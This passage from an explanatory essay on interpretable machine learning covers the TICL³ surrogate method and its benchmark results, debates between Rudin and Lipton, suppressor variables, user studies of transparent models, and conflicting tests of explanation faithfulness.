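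NIMO can't learn a curve in a single feature, because a feature's coefficient can't depend on the feature itself. When the true function was x₁² + x₂² + x₃² plus noise, NIMO's error was 5.34, about the same as linear regression's 5.31, while LassoNet's was 1.03. Adding squares and products as features reduced NIMO's error to 1.01. A neural additive model has the opposite weakness, since it can represent the squares but not a product of two features.

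### How TICL³ builds a formula

TICL³, which Eisenberg and colleagues published in October 2026, relies on a tabular foundation model. This is a network that its developers have already trained on a very large number of datasets, often artificial ones. Given the labelled rows of a new table, it predicts the labels of other rows without further training. TICL³ uses one called TabICLv2, in five steps:

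1. Divide the training rows into five groups. For each group, TabICLv2 predicts class probabilities from the labelled rows of the other four. TICL³ stores these probabilities, along with the list of numbers that represents each row inside TabICLv2.
2. Fit one linear model to the stored probabilities of all rows, with L1 and L2 penalties. This is the shared part.
3. For a new case, find the 400 training rows whose internal representations are most similar to its own.
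4. Fit another penalised linear model to the errors that the shared model makes on those rows, giving the most similar rows the most weight.
5. Add the coefficients and constants of the two models, and use the total to make the prediction.

If the shared model adds 0.10 to the probability of default for each late payment, and the correction for similar applicants is 0.05, the combined coefficient is 0.15. Eisenberg and colleagues measure contributions relative to the average case. If the average is one late payment, an applicant with two gets a contribution of +0.15. The program then limits each class's score to between 0 and 1 and rescales the scores to add up to 1. The contributions don't cover this last adjustment.

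Both linear models are trained to match TabICLv2's probabilities rather than the true labels. TICL³ is therefore a surrogate that replaces the model it imitates, as Frosst and Hinton had proposed for their soft tree.

Eisenberg and colleagues prove a limit on how far its scores, before that adjustment, can be from TabICLv2's probabilities. The limit is lower if

- the shared model's errors change slowly from one internal representation to another,
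- the chosen rows are similar to the new case,
- TabICLv2's output depends little on which labelled rows it receives,
- the new case's features are close to the weighted average of its neighbours' features, and
- the L2 penalty is strong.

With the penalty they used, the limit is more than 12 times as high one unit away from that average as it is at the average. They did not measure how fast the errors change, so the theorem shows what the method depends on but doesn't guarantee a particular accuracy. It also doesn't show that fitting coefficients to the neighbours' errors is better than adding their average error.

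### Accuracy in 386 evaluations

Eisenberg and colleagues ran 386 evaluations, each on a dataset from one of four benchmark collections, with at most 1,600 training rows. They compared TICL³ with other readable models, including explainable boosting machines, which build additive curves from small decision trees. They also compared it with the method from *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (Miftachov, Charron and Valentin, 2026), which predicts with a weighted average of training labels. A reader can therefore see which past applicants influenced a prediction but gets no coefficients.

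The table shows accuracy in percent. The last column weights each collection by its number of datasets:

| Method | CC-18 | TabArena-Lite | TALENT | BeyondArena | Average points behind TabICLv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabICLv2 | 87.2 | 88.0 | 83.0 | 83.9 | – |
| TICL³ | 85.6 | 87.7 | 81.7 | 83.3 | 1.1 |
| CatBoost | 84.9 | 86.6 | 79.9 | 82.4 | 2.4 |
| Weighted average of labels | 82.6 | 87.5 | 80.6 | 82.5 | 2.4 |
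| Explainable boosting machine | 84.0 | 86.5 | 77.9 | 82.5 | 3.5 |
| Neural additive model | 82.7 | 85.9 | 77.4 | 80.8 | 4.4 |
| Logistic regression | 76.4 | 80.6 | 73.8 | 78.0 | 8.5 |

TICL³ was more accurate than CatBoost in 266 of the 386 evaluations. But CatBoost ran with fixed settings, and tuning might have narrowed the difference.

In a separate test on ten datasets, the shared model did not improve accuracy. The combined model, which adds the corrections to the shared model, was 89.9 percent accurate, compared with 90.2 percent for the local formulas alone and 76.1 percent for the shared model alone. Eisenberg and colleagues report that the combined model did give every case some nonzero contributions, while the local formulas alone did so for only 68 percent of cases.

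That benefit is doubtful. If TabICLv2 gives nearly the same probabilities to all of a case's neighbours, a formula with no coefficients describes them well. The shared model then adds coefficients that the correction has to cancel, and the penalties discourage it from cancelling them completely. The shared model still shows how features relate to predictions across the dataset, but only as well as a model with 76 percent accuracy can.

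### Finding the right features

To test the explanations, Eisenberg and colleagues used four artificial tasks in which they knew which features determined each label. In one, the sign of the eleventh feature decides whether the label depends on the product of the first two features or on the squares of the next four. Each method could pick as many features as the correct answer contained. The score is F1, which is 1 for a perfect choice:

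| Method | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TICL³ | 0.512 | 0.540 | 0.554 | 0.548 | 0.539 |
| MAPLE | 0.408 | 0.480 | 0.455 | 0.624 | 0.492 |
| LIME on TabICLv2 | 0.517 | 0.640 | 0.713 | 0.964 | 0.709 |
| Kernel SHAP on TabICLv2 | 0.525 | 0.616 | 0.689 | 0.556 | 0.597 |
| Random choice | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.04 | 0.31 |

MAPLE also fits a linear formula to similar cases, but finds those cases with a random forest. TICL³ had the highest mean among the models that make predictions with their own formulas. All four post-hoc methods applied to TabICLv2 beat TICL³ on every task. Eisenberg and colleagues don't treat these methods as direct competitors because the methods' scores don't produce predictions. But a biologist looking for the genes behind a disease would have done better with LIME than with TICL³ on these tasks.

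On real data, the researchers kept up to ten of the highest-ranked features for each case, replaced the rest with averages, and trained a simple classifier to reproduce TICL³'s predictions. The classifier matched them in 88.6 percent of cases with TICL³'s own ranking and 81.3 percent with LIME's. It could also have used which features remained, as well as their values, to reproduce the predictions. Jethani and colleagues had described this problem, but the researchers did not test for it.

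### What the contributions leave out

Eisenberg and colleagues say the contributions don't show how a feature affected the internal representation, the choice of neighbours or the fitted coefficients. The eleventh feature in the artificial task above could therefore get hardly any weight, like income in the earlier example of a lender with two rules. An applicant whose income changes may also get different neighbours and a different formula, so the old coefficients may not predict the new decision. Even a small change can replace some of the 400 rows and change the explanation abruptly.

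A faster version of TICL³ blends formulas that it has fitted in advance around up to 64 training rows. For 44 percent of the real cases tested, every coefficient for the predicted class was zero. The features could still change the predictions for these cases by determining which formulas the program blended, but the coefficients did not show that influence.

### Cost per query

TICL³ took 27 milliseconds per case to make a prediction and explain it. LIME took 14.6 seconds and Kernel SHAP 53.7 seconds to explain the same model, because they run it on many altered inputs and TICL³ has to fit a new formula for each. The gap would be smaller if LIME and Kernel SHAP explained TabICLv2 directly, because it predicts faster. On the CC-18 datasets, a single copy of TabICLv2 took an average of 0.75 seconds to predict all of a dataset's test cases, while TICL³ took 6.85 seconds.

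Using 30 neighbours instead of 400, with fewer fitting steps, cut this to 1.5 seconds and raised accuracy by half a point. But in a separate test, deleting the explanation's top-ranked features lowered the predicted probability less consistently with 30 neighbours than with 400.

### The price of readability now

In these evaluations, accuracy was 8.5 points lower than TabICLv2's with one fixed linear formula, about four points lower with fixed curves, and about one point lower with a formula corrected for each case. The right choice still depends on the dataset, and logistic regression was good enough for most of the datasets Hammer and colleagues used.

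TabICLv2 is no longer among the best models, so the gap between TICL³ and the most accurate black boxes is probably wider than 1.1 points. *TabFM* (2026) reported in September that its model led the foundation models it was compared with when none was tuned. By October, that model was sixth on the TabArena leaderboard and TabICLv2 was 16th of 99 methods (full leaderboard reproduced in *TabAbax*, Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026). The leading model, Kumo-Tabular, was 396 Elo points ahead of TabICLv2. A lead of 400 points means winning about ten comparisons out of eleven.

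Elo ratings are based on how often a method wins, not by how much, so they don't convert into points of accuracy. The average gap to the best method on each dataset gives some idea of the margins. On BeyondArena, Cheng and colleagues list a gap of 7.8 percent for the leading model, 16.0 percent for TabICLv2 and 29.0 percent for the best linear model. Linear models were also at the bottom of the original leaderboard in *TabArena* (2025).

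Eisenberg and colleagues tested TICL³ only with TabICLv2. A better foundation model would supply better probabilities to copy, but a linear formula might also lose more of what that model had learned. The method needs access to the model's internal representations, so a lender cannot use it with a model they can only query.

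## What people can and cannot learn from a linear model or a tree

TICL³ and the methods before it all give the reader a linear formula or a tree. Researchers have argued since at least 2016 about whether having one means the reader understands the decision.

### Rudin's case for simple models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that courts and hospitals should use models people can read instead of black boxes that are explained afterwards. If an explanation matched the black box perfectly, nobody would need the black box. If it matches for 90 percent of people, the other 10 percent get a false account of the decisions made about them.

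This argument applies to surrogates such as TREPAN's trees, but less well to networks that compute a new formula for each input. A B-cos network's formula for one image is exact, but people still need the network to get the formula for the next image.

Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It requires more than 130 pieces of information. On data from Broward County, Florida, this list of rules was about as accurate:

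- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

A program called CORELS found the list by minimising the error rate plus λ times the number of rules. If λ is 0.01, each rule must lower the error rate by at least one percentage point to be included.

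A judge can see that the list ignores the seriousness of the current charge. COMPAS ignores it too, but Rudin thinks many judges may not know that. Longer forms are also more likely to contain typing errors. If each entry has an independent 1 percent chance of being wrong, 73 percent of forms with 130 entries contain a mistake, compared with 3 percent of forms with three.

COMPAS also shows how a surrogate can mislead. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race, even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin thinks COMPAS may not use race at all, because its formula seems nonlinear. A linear model can't fit a curved effect of age, and because race is correlated with age in these data, some of that effect could appear as an effect of race.

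Rudin calls the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth for tables of meaningful features. This trade-off is the usual reason given for using black boxes. In a 2018 competition, FICO asked entrants to build a black box that predicted credit defaults and to explain it, but interpretable models did just as well. Rudin explains this with the "Rashomon set", the models whose accuracy is close to the best. Because data are finite, this set may contain many different models, and if it is large and varied, it probably includes a simple one.

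That is a reason to look for a simple model, but it doesn't guarantee that one exists for a given dataset. In Eisenberg and colleagues' evaluations, logistic regression and explainable boosting machines were less accurate on average than TabICLv2. But those evaluations used fixed tables, and Rudin expects readable models to help people improve the data. In Rudin's work on predicting failures in New York's power grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1 percent, but interpreting the results and reprocessing the data improved it significantly.

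Rudin suggests that regulators ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker proposal would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same task.

### Lipton's objection and Rudin's answers

Lipton had already objected to calling linear models and trees interpretable as a class. People may disagree about how long it is reasonable to spend working through a model by hand, but Lipton argues that human limits keep their answers within a few orders of magnitude of each other. A linear model with 4,000 features needs 4,000 multiplications for one prediction, while the lender's two-neuron network in the first section needs three.

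Lipton grants linear models one advantage over deep networks, a mathematical proof that their training will converge to a unique solution. Lipton also defends post-hoc explanations. People explain their own decisions afterwards, perhaps through a different process from the one that led to the decisions, and others still find the explanations useful. Explaining a network afterwards also does not reduce its accuracy.

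Rudin's list of three rules easily passes Lipton's test, and Rudin agrees that no single definition of interpretability suits every field. The two differ more over large models, where Rudin argues that a model can fill several pages and still yield short reasons. For example, a lender might decline anyone who meets at least one of several hundred conditions, such as "at least one recent delinquency and a high percentage of delinquent trades". A declined applicant needs to see only one condition that applies.

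Naming one condition that an applicant met explains why the lender declined, but it may not help the applicant get a loan. Someone who meets two of the conditions for being declined and fixes only one will be declined again. To explain an approval, the lender would have to show that none of the conditions applied.

Critics also complain that a small change in the training data can produce a completely different tree. Rudin sees this as an advantage, because an expert can choose the most readable of several equally accurate trees. But the choice of tree can change what happens to individuals, as it could have for many of the hospital patients in Schaaf and colleagues' retraining experiment.

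### Coefficients of correlated features

Even a short linear formula can mislead if its features are correlated. Suppose a lender records the debt ratio twice, from two sources that always agree. These pairs of coefficients give every applicant the same score:

| First record | Second record |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 |
| 0.025 | 0.025 |
| 0.25 | −0.20 |

A reader of the last pair might think that a high value in the second record helps an applicant. An L2 penalty would select the even split, but nothing in the data supports that choice over the others. Real features are rarely perfectly correlated, but their coefficients can still vary a lot between similar datasets. Kia, Vega Pons and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability of Multivariate Brain Maps in Linear Brain Decoding*, give high correlations as one reason why the weights of linear classifiers are hard to interpret in brain imaging.

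A coefficient can also change sign when someone adds a feature. Lipton's example is flu vaccination, whose coefficient may be positive or negative depending on whether the model includes indicators of old age, infancy or weak immunity. With invented numbers for equally large groups of old and young people:

| | Share vaccinated (%) | Flu risk if vaccinated (%) | Flu risk if not (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
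| Old | 80 | 10 | 20 |
| Young | 20 | 2 | 4 |
| Everyone | 50 | 8.4 | 7.2 |

Vaccination halves the risk in both age groups. But most vaccinated people are old, and old people are at higher risk, so a model without age gives vaccination a positive coefficient. A bank that checks whether each coefficient has a sensible sign could have the same problem if its model leaves out a feature.

### Suppressor variables

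A suppressor variable is a feature that carries no information about the outcome by itself but improves predictions when combined with other features. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues warned brain researchers about such features in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2014). A simple example has two features:

x₁ = y + d
x₂ = d

Here y is the quantity to predict and d is unrelated noise. One microphone might record a voice and the hum of a machine, while another records only the hum. The perfect rule is y = x₁ − x₂, with coefficients 1 and −1. Four equally common cases show how it works:

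| y | d | x₁ | x₂ | x₁ − x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

y is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whether x₂ is 0 or 2. A linear formula that uses only x₁ can account for at most 20 percent of the variance in y, and adding x₂ raises this to 100 percent. The two coefficients are equally large, so a reader who took their size as a measure of association with y would wrongly conclude that x₂ is as strongly associated with y as x₁ is.

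Mistakes like this could be serious for a surgeon who uses brain recordings to decide where to remove tissue, because a large coefficient might belong to a site that records only noise.

For linear models, one remedy is to measure how each feature varies with the quantity of interest. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, call this the activation pattern. In the example, x₁ contains y once and x₂ doesn't contain it, so the pattern is (1, 0). A researcher can calculate the pattern from data by dividing each feature's covariance with the model's output by the variance of the output. Here that gives 0.25/0.25 = 1 for x₁ and 0/0.25 = 0 for x₂.

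The pattern correctly shows that only x₁ varies with y, but it is not the rule the model uses. Predicting y with the coefficients (1, 0) would give x₁, which still contains the noise. Gjølbye and colleagues also propose PatternLocal, which extends the remedy to nonlinear models by starting from a local linear model such as LIME's.

Post-hoc methods don't avoid the problem. In tests on artificial linear data, *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) found that LIME, SHAP and several other methods assigned importance to suppressors. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) derived formulas for the importance that common methods assign to each feature in a two-feature example. According to *cc-Shapley* (2026), researchers have since extended the warning to additive models and locally linear explanations, so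 it also applies to neural additive models and mesomorphic networks.

*cc-Shapley* also gives a causal account of suppressors. Both y and d affect x₁, which makes x₁ a "collider". The two causes are unrelated in general, but once x₁ is fixed, a larger d implies a smaller y. This makes x₂ useful to a model that also has x₁. *The effect of whitening* (2026) points out that suppressors can also arise in photographs when the background is correlated with the foreground.

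Wilming and colleagues consider it an error for a method to give importance to a feature that is unrelated to the outcome. Someone who wants to know how the model works would disagree, since the perfect rule fails without x₂. But the suppressor would mislead someone who wants to change the outcome. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) notes that advice on how to get a different prediction may include changing suppressors, which has no effect on the real outcome. *Scrutinizing XAI* warns that a doctor who sees high importance on a feature known to be unrelated to a disease may wrongly stop trusting a good model. It also cautions that the effect of suppressors in practice is hard to estimate and may vary between fields.

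### Experiments with a transparent linear model

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether seeing a linear model's coefficients helps people use it. In four experiments, 3,800 people recruited online estimated the prices of New York flats, and most of them had a model's help. The model used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and people saw either its coefficients or a black box. The researchers built the two models to give the same predictions for nearly all the flats shown, so any difference in people's behaviour came from the presentation.

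The first experiment had 1,250 participants. About 250 estimated prices without a model. The others guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate. Those who saw the two-feature formula guessed the model's predictions best, while those who saw all eight coefficients did worse than even people who saw no coefficients. The largest gap in average error between groups was $129,000, for flats that sold for $1.2 million on average. Eight features is few compared with the datasets in earlier sections, so this result supports Lipton's doubts about larger linear models.

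People with the two-feature formula reported slightly more confidence in the model than people with the eight-feature black box, but they didn't follow its predictions significantly more closely. On ordinary flats, everyone would have been more accurate if they had copied the model.

The researchers also included unusual flats for which the model's price was much too high. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it valued a one-bedroom flat with three bathrooms in 726 square feet at $1.5 million. People who could see the coefficients corrected the price less than people with a black box did, even though they should have been able to spot the problem. Those with the two-feature formula estimated $1.48 million on average.

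A second experiment, with 750 people and prices divided by ten, gave much the same results. In the third, 1,000 people estimated every price before seeing the model, and the researchers measured how far each person then moved towards its prediction. Someone who raised their estimate from $1.0 million to $1.2 million after seeing a prediction of $1.4 million had moved halfway. Transparency made no significant difference to how far people moved, and this time people with a transparent model corrected its mistakes about as well as the others.

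Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the coefficients had distracted people from the odd combination of rooms. In the last experiment, with 800 people, they showed half the participants a warning that a flat was unusual. As before, people who saw the coefficients corrected the model less than those who didn't, but this difference disappeared among participants who got the warning. The result is consistent with distraction, although the researchers didn't observe how people reached their estimates.

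The participants were members of the public, so the results may not apply to a bank's model reviewers. But expertise may not prevent misuse. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues cite a study by Kaur and others in which data scientists trusted additive models and SHAP too much and misused them. In the surveys of Neural-Backed Decision Trees, people also found a path convincing when it led to the wrong class.

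### A 2026 experiment with trees

Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Editable XAI*, asked 43 students to predict the output of networks that classified incomes, house prices and heart disease. Each network came with a small tree that imitated it. One group could only read the tree. Another could rewrite it, and the program then changed the network to match. A third group could also ask the program to improve their edits. The table shows how often people in two of the groups predicted the network correctly, in percent:

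| Task | Read-only, tree hidden | Read-only, tree shown | Editable, tree hidden | Editable, tree shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 66.6 | 77.1 | 80.6 | 87.5 |
| House price | 61.6 | 61.9 | 82.5 | 89.6 |
| Heart disease | 60.5 | 74.4 | 89.2 | 92.8 |

The trees matched the networks in about 97 percent of cases on average, so a person who followed the tree exactly should have predicted nearly every output. The read-only group did much worse, and for house prices the tree hardly helped. This may be partly because Chen and colleagues had first taught everyone a rule that differed from what the read-only network had learned.

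Chen and colleagues attribute the other groups' success to active learning. But these participants had changed their networks to follow their own rules, so they already knew the rules they were predicting. The changes also lowered the networks' accuracy on their original data, which averaged 78.9 percent for the read-only group, 59.8 percent for people who edited alone and 69.9 percent for those who had the program's help. The experiment shows that people can predict a model better if it follows their own rules, but not that editing helps them understand a model that follows different ones.

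### How hard it is to find a short reason

People might do better with a short reason than with a whole tree. Computer scientists study one kind of short reason, a set of features whose values guarantee a decision whatever the values of the other features. For the applicant in the first section, with an income of 60, a debt ratio of 40 and two late payments, a change in any one feature could reverse the linear classifier's decision, so the smallest set that guarantees "decline" contains all three.

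The tests on the path to a leaf guarantee a tree's answer, but some of them may be redundant. The lender's tree in the first section declines applicants with a debt ratio above 35 percent if they have more than one late payment, and above 50 percent otherwise. An applicant with two late payments and a debt ratio of 55 percent follows the path "more than one late payment, debt ratio above 35 percent". The path includes the late payments, but they made no difference to the decision, because 55 percent is above both cutoffs.

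A program can detect this by varying one feature while keeping the others fixed, and checking every leaf the applicant could then reach. If all those leaves give the same answer, the program can drop the feature and try the next. This is fast, but the remaining set of features may not be the smallest possible, because the result can depend on the order in which they are tried.

Finding the smallest set is much harder. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) summarise the known results, including some for sets that settle the answer only with high probability. In their example, guaranteeing a loan approval takes six conditions, while two conditions, on income and debt, leave a 2 percent chance of a different decision. Deciding whether a sufficiently reliable set of a given size exists is NP-hard for decision trees. For networks it is NP^PP-hard, which is probably harder still, because checking a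 proposed set can require counting over an enormous number of inputs. Even approximating the smallest set to within a factor of d^0.9, where d is the number of features, is NP-hard for both trees and networks. With 100 features, that factor is 63.

The problem is easier for linear classifiers. Koriche and colleagues report a fast approximate solution to a relaxed version of it. These are worst-case results about large models, so it can still be practical to find the shortest reason in a tree with five tests. But they show that a tree can be easy to run and still hard to summarise, even for a computer.

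Koriche and colleagues use linear formulas with at most k nonzero coefficients, which must match the model's output exactly for the case being explained. They choose k to suit human limits, citing research that people can hold about seven items in short-term memory but can handle only four or five interacting variables. Finding the best such formula for a network is NP^PP-hard, so they minimise the formula's error on altered copies of the case instead. They prove that the error they want to minimise is at most (1 + e^−σ)^k times the error on these copies, where a larger σ keeps the copies closer to the original. With five coefficients, the factor is 1.27 when σ = 3 and 32 when σ = 0, where the copies can be anywhere.

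### Pixels and word embeddings

These limits are on the number of features, but a short list helps only if each feature means something. Lipton's decomposability requires this of every input. Debt ratio meets the requirement, but the brightness of the pixel in row 80 and column 112 does not, because the same pixel shows something else if the object in the picture moves slightly to the left. Rudin, who recommends sparse models for data in tables, writes that "sparsity in pixel space does not make sense".

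A heat map shows where the important pixels are, but not how the network uses them. In Rudin's example, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look almost the same for one picture of a dog. Rudin favours networks that compare parts of an image with parts of training images, such as a bird's head with a typical sparrow's head, and add up the similarities. A person can look at the two parts, but the network has learned its own measure of similarity. Zheng and colleagues exploited this learned measure in their attack on PrototypeDL, an earlier network of this kind.

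The entries of a word embedding are even less meaningful, because the axes are arbitrary. Suppose a word has the embedding (2, 1) and a linear classifier has the coefficients (1, 1). The entries contribute 2 and 1, for a total of 3. Rotating the axes can turn the embedding into (2, −1) and the coefficients into (1.4, −0.2). The total is still 3, but the contributions are now 2.8 and 0.2. The rotation changes no predictions, so there is no fact about which entry mattered more.

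A word's total contribution doesn't depend on the choice of axes, which is a good reason to add up its entries, as B-cos language models do. But a word can still be a poor unit of explanation if its effect depends on its neighbours. In "not bad", for example, neither word has a clear contribution apart from the other.

### When tests of faithfulness disagree

With meaningful features, one could still hope to choose between explanations by testing their faithfulness. But Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, showed that common tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Two of these tests apply to an explanation that names a set of features R:

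sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R kept)
comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x with R removed)

Here s is the model's score for its answer. A good explanation has low sufficiency, because the score falls little when the model sees only the named features, and high comprehensiveness, because the score falls a lot when those features are removed.

Suppose a network gives most applicants a 10 percent chance of default. Late payments raise it to 60 percent. High debt and low income together raise it to 90 percent, but neither has any effect alone. An applicant with all three problems gets 90 percent. The scores below are in percentage points:

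| Explanation | Score with only this feature | Sufficiency | Score without this feature | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 60 | 30 | 90 | 0 |
| High debt | 10 | 80 | 60 | 30 |

The sufficiency test favours "late payments" because they have more effect by themselves. The comprehensiveness test favours "high debt" because removing the late payments would not help this applicant. Neither test is wrong. Shanklin and colleagues prove that both tests can also conflict with infidelity, which measures how well a list of contributions predicts the change in score when the input changes.

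They conclude that how faithful an explanation is depends on what it is taken to claim. A practical setting can narrow the possible claims, and their example is the notices that US lenders must send when refusing credit. A notice must state the "principal reasons" for the refusal, and these must accurately describe the factors that the lender scored. The official interpretation gives two example methods, which compare the applicant with either the average of all applicants or the average of those who only just passed, but it doesn't require any particular method.

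These can give different answers even for the loan formula in the first section. With invented averages, the applicant's shortfalls, each the coefficient times the difference from the average, are:

| | Applicant | Average of all | Shortfall | Average of those just approved | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income ($ thousands) | 60 | 80 | 0.40 | 65 | 0.10 |
| Debt ratio (%) | 40 | 32 | 0.40 | 30 | **0.50** |
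| Late payments | 2 | 1 | **0.60** | 1.8 | 0.12 |

The main reason is late payments in the first comparison and debt in the second. A procedure from researchers at Wells Fargo also compares the applicant with another profile, that of an approved applicant. It uses a version of Shapley values to divide the difference in score among groups of features. For a linear model, this is the calculation in the table with the approved profile in place of the average.

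Shanklin and colleagues look to the purposes of the notices for guidance. Lawmakers wanted to discourage discrimination by making lenders disclose the real grounds for a refusal, and to show applicants where they fell short. An applicant who wants to know what to improve may learn more from the comparison with people who were barely approved. But no one can tell from the formula which comparison to use, even if the lender publishes every coefficient.
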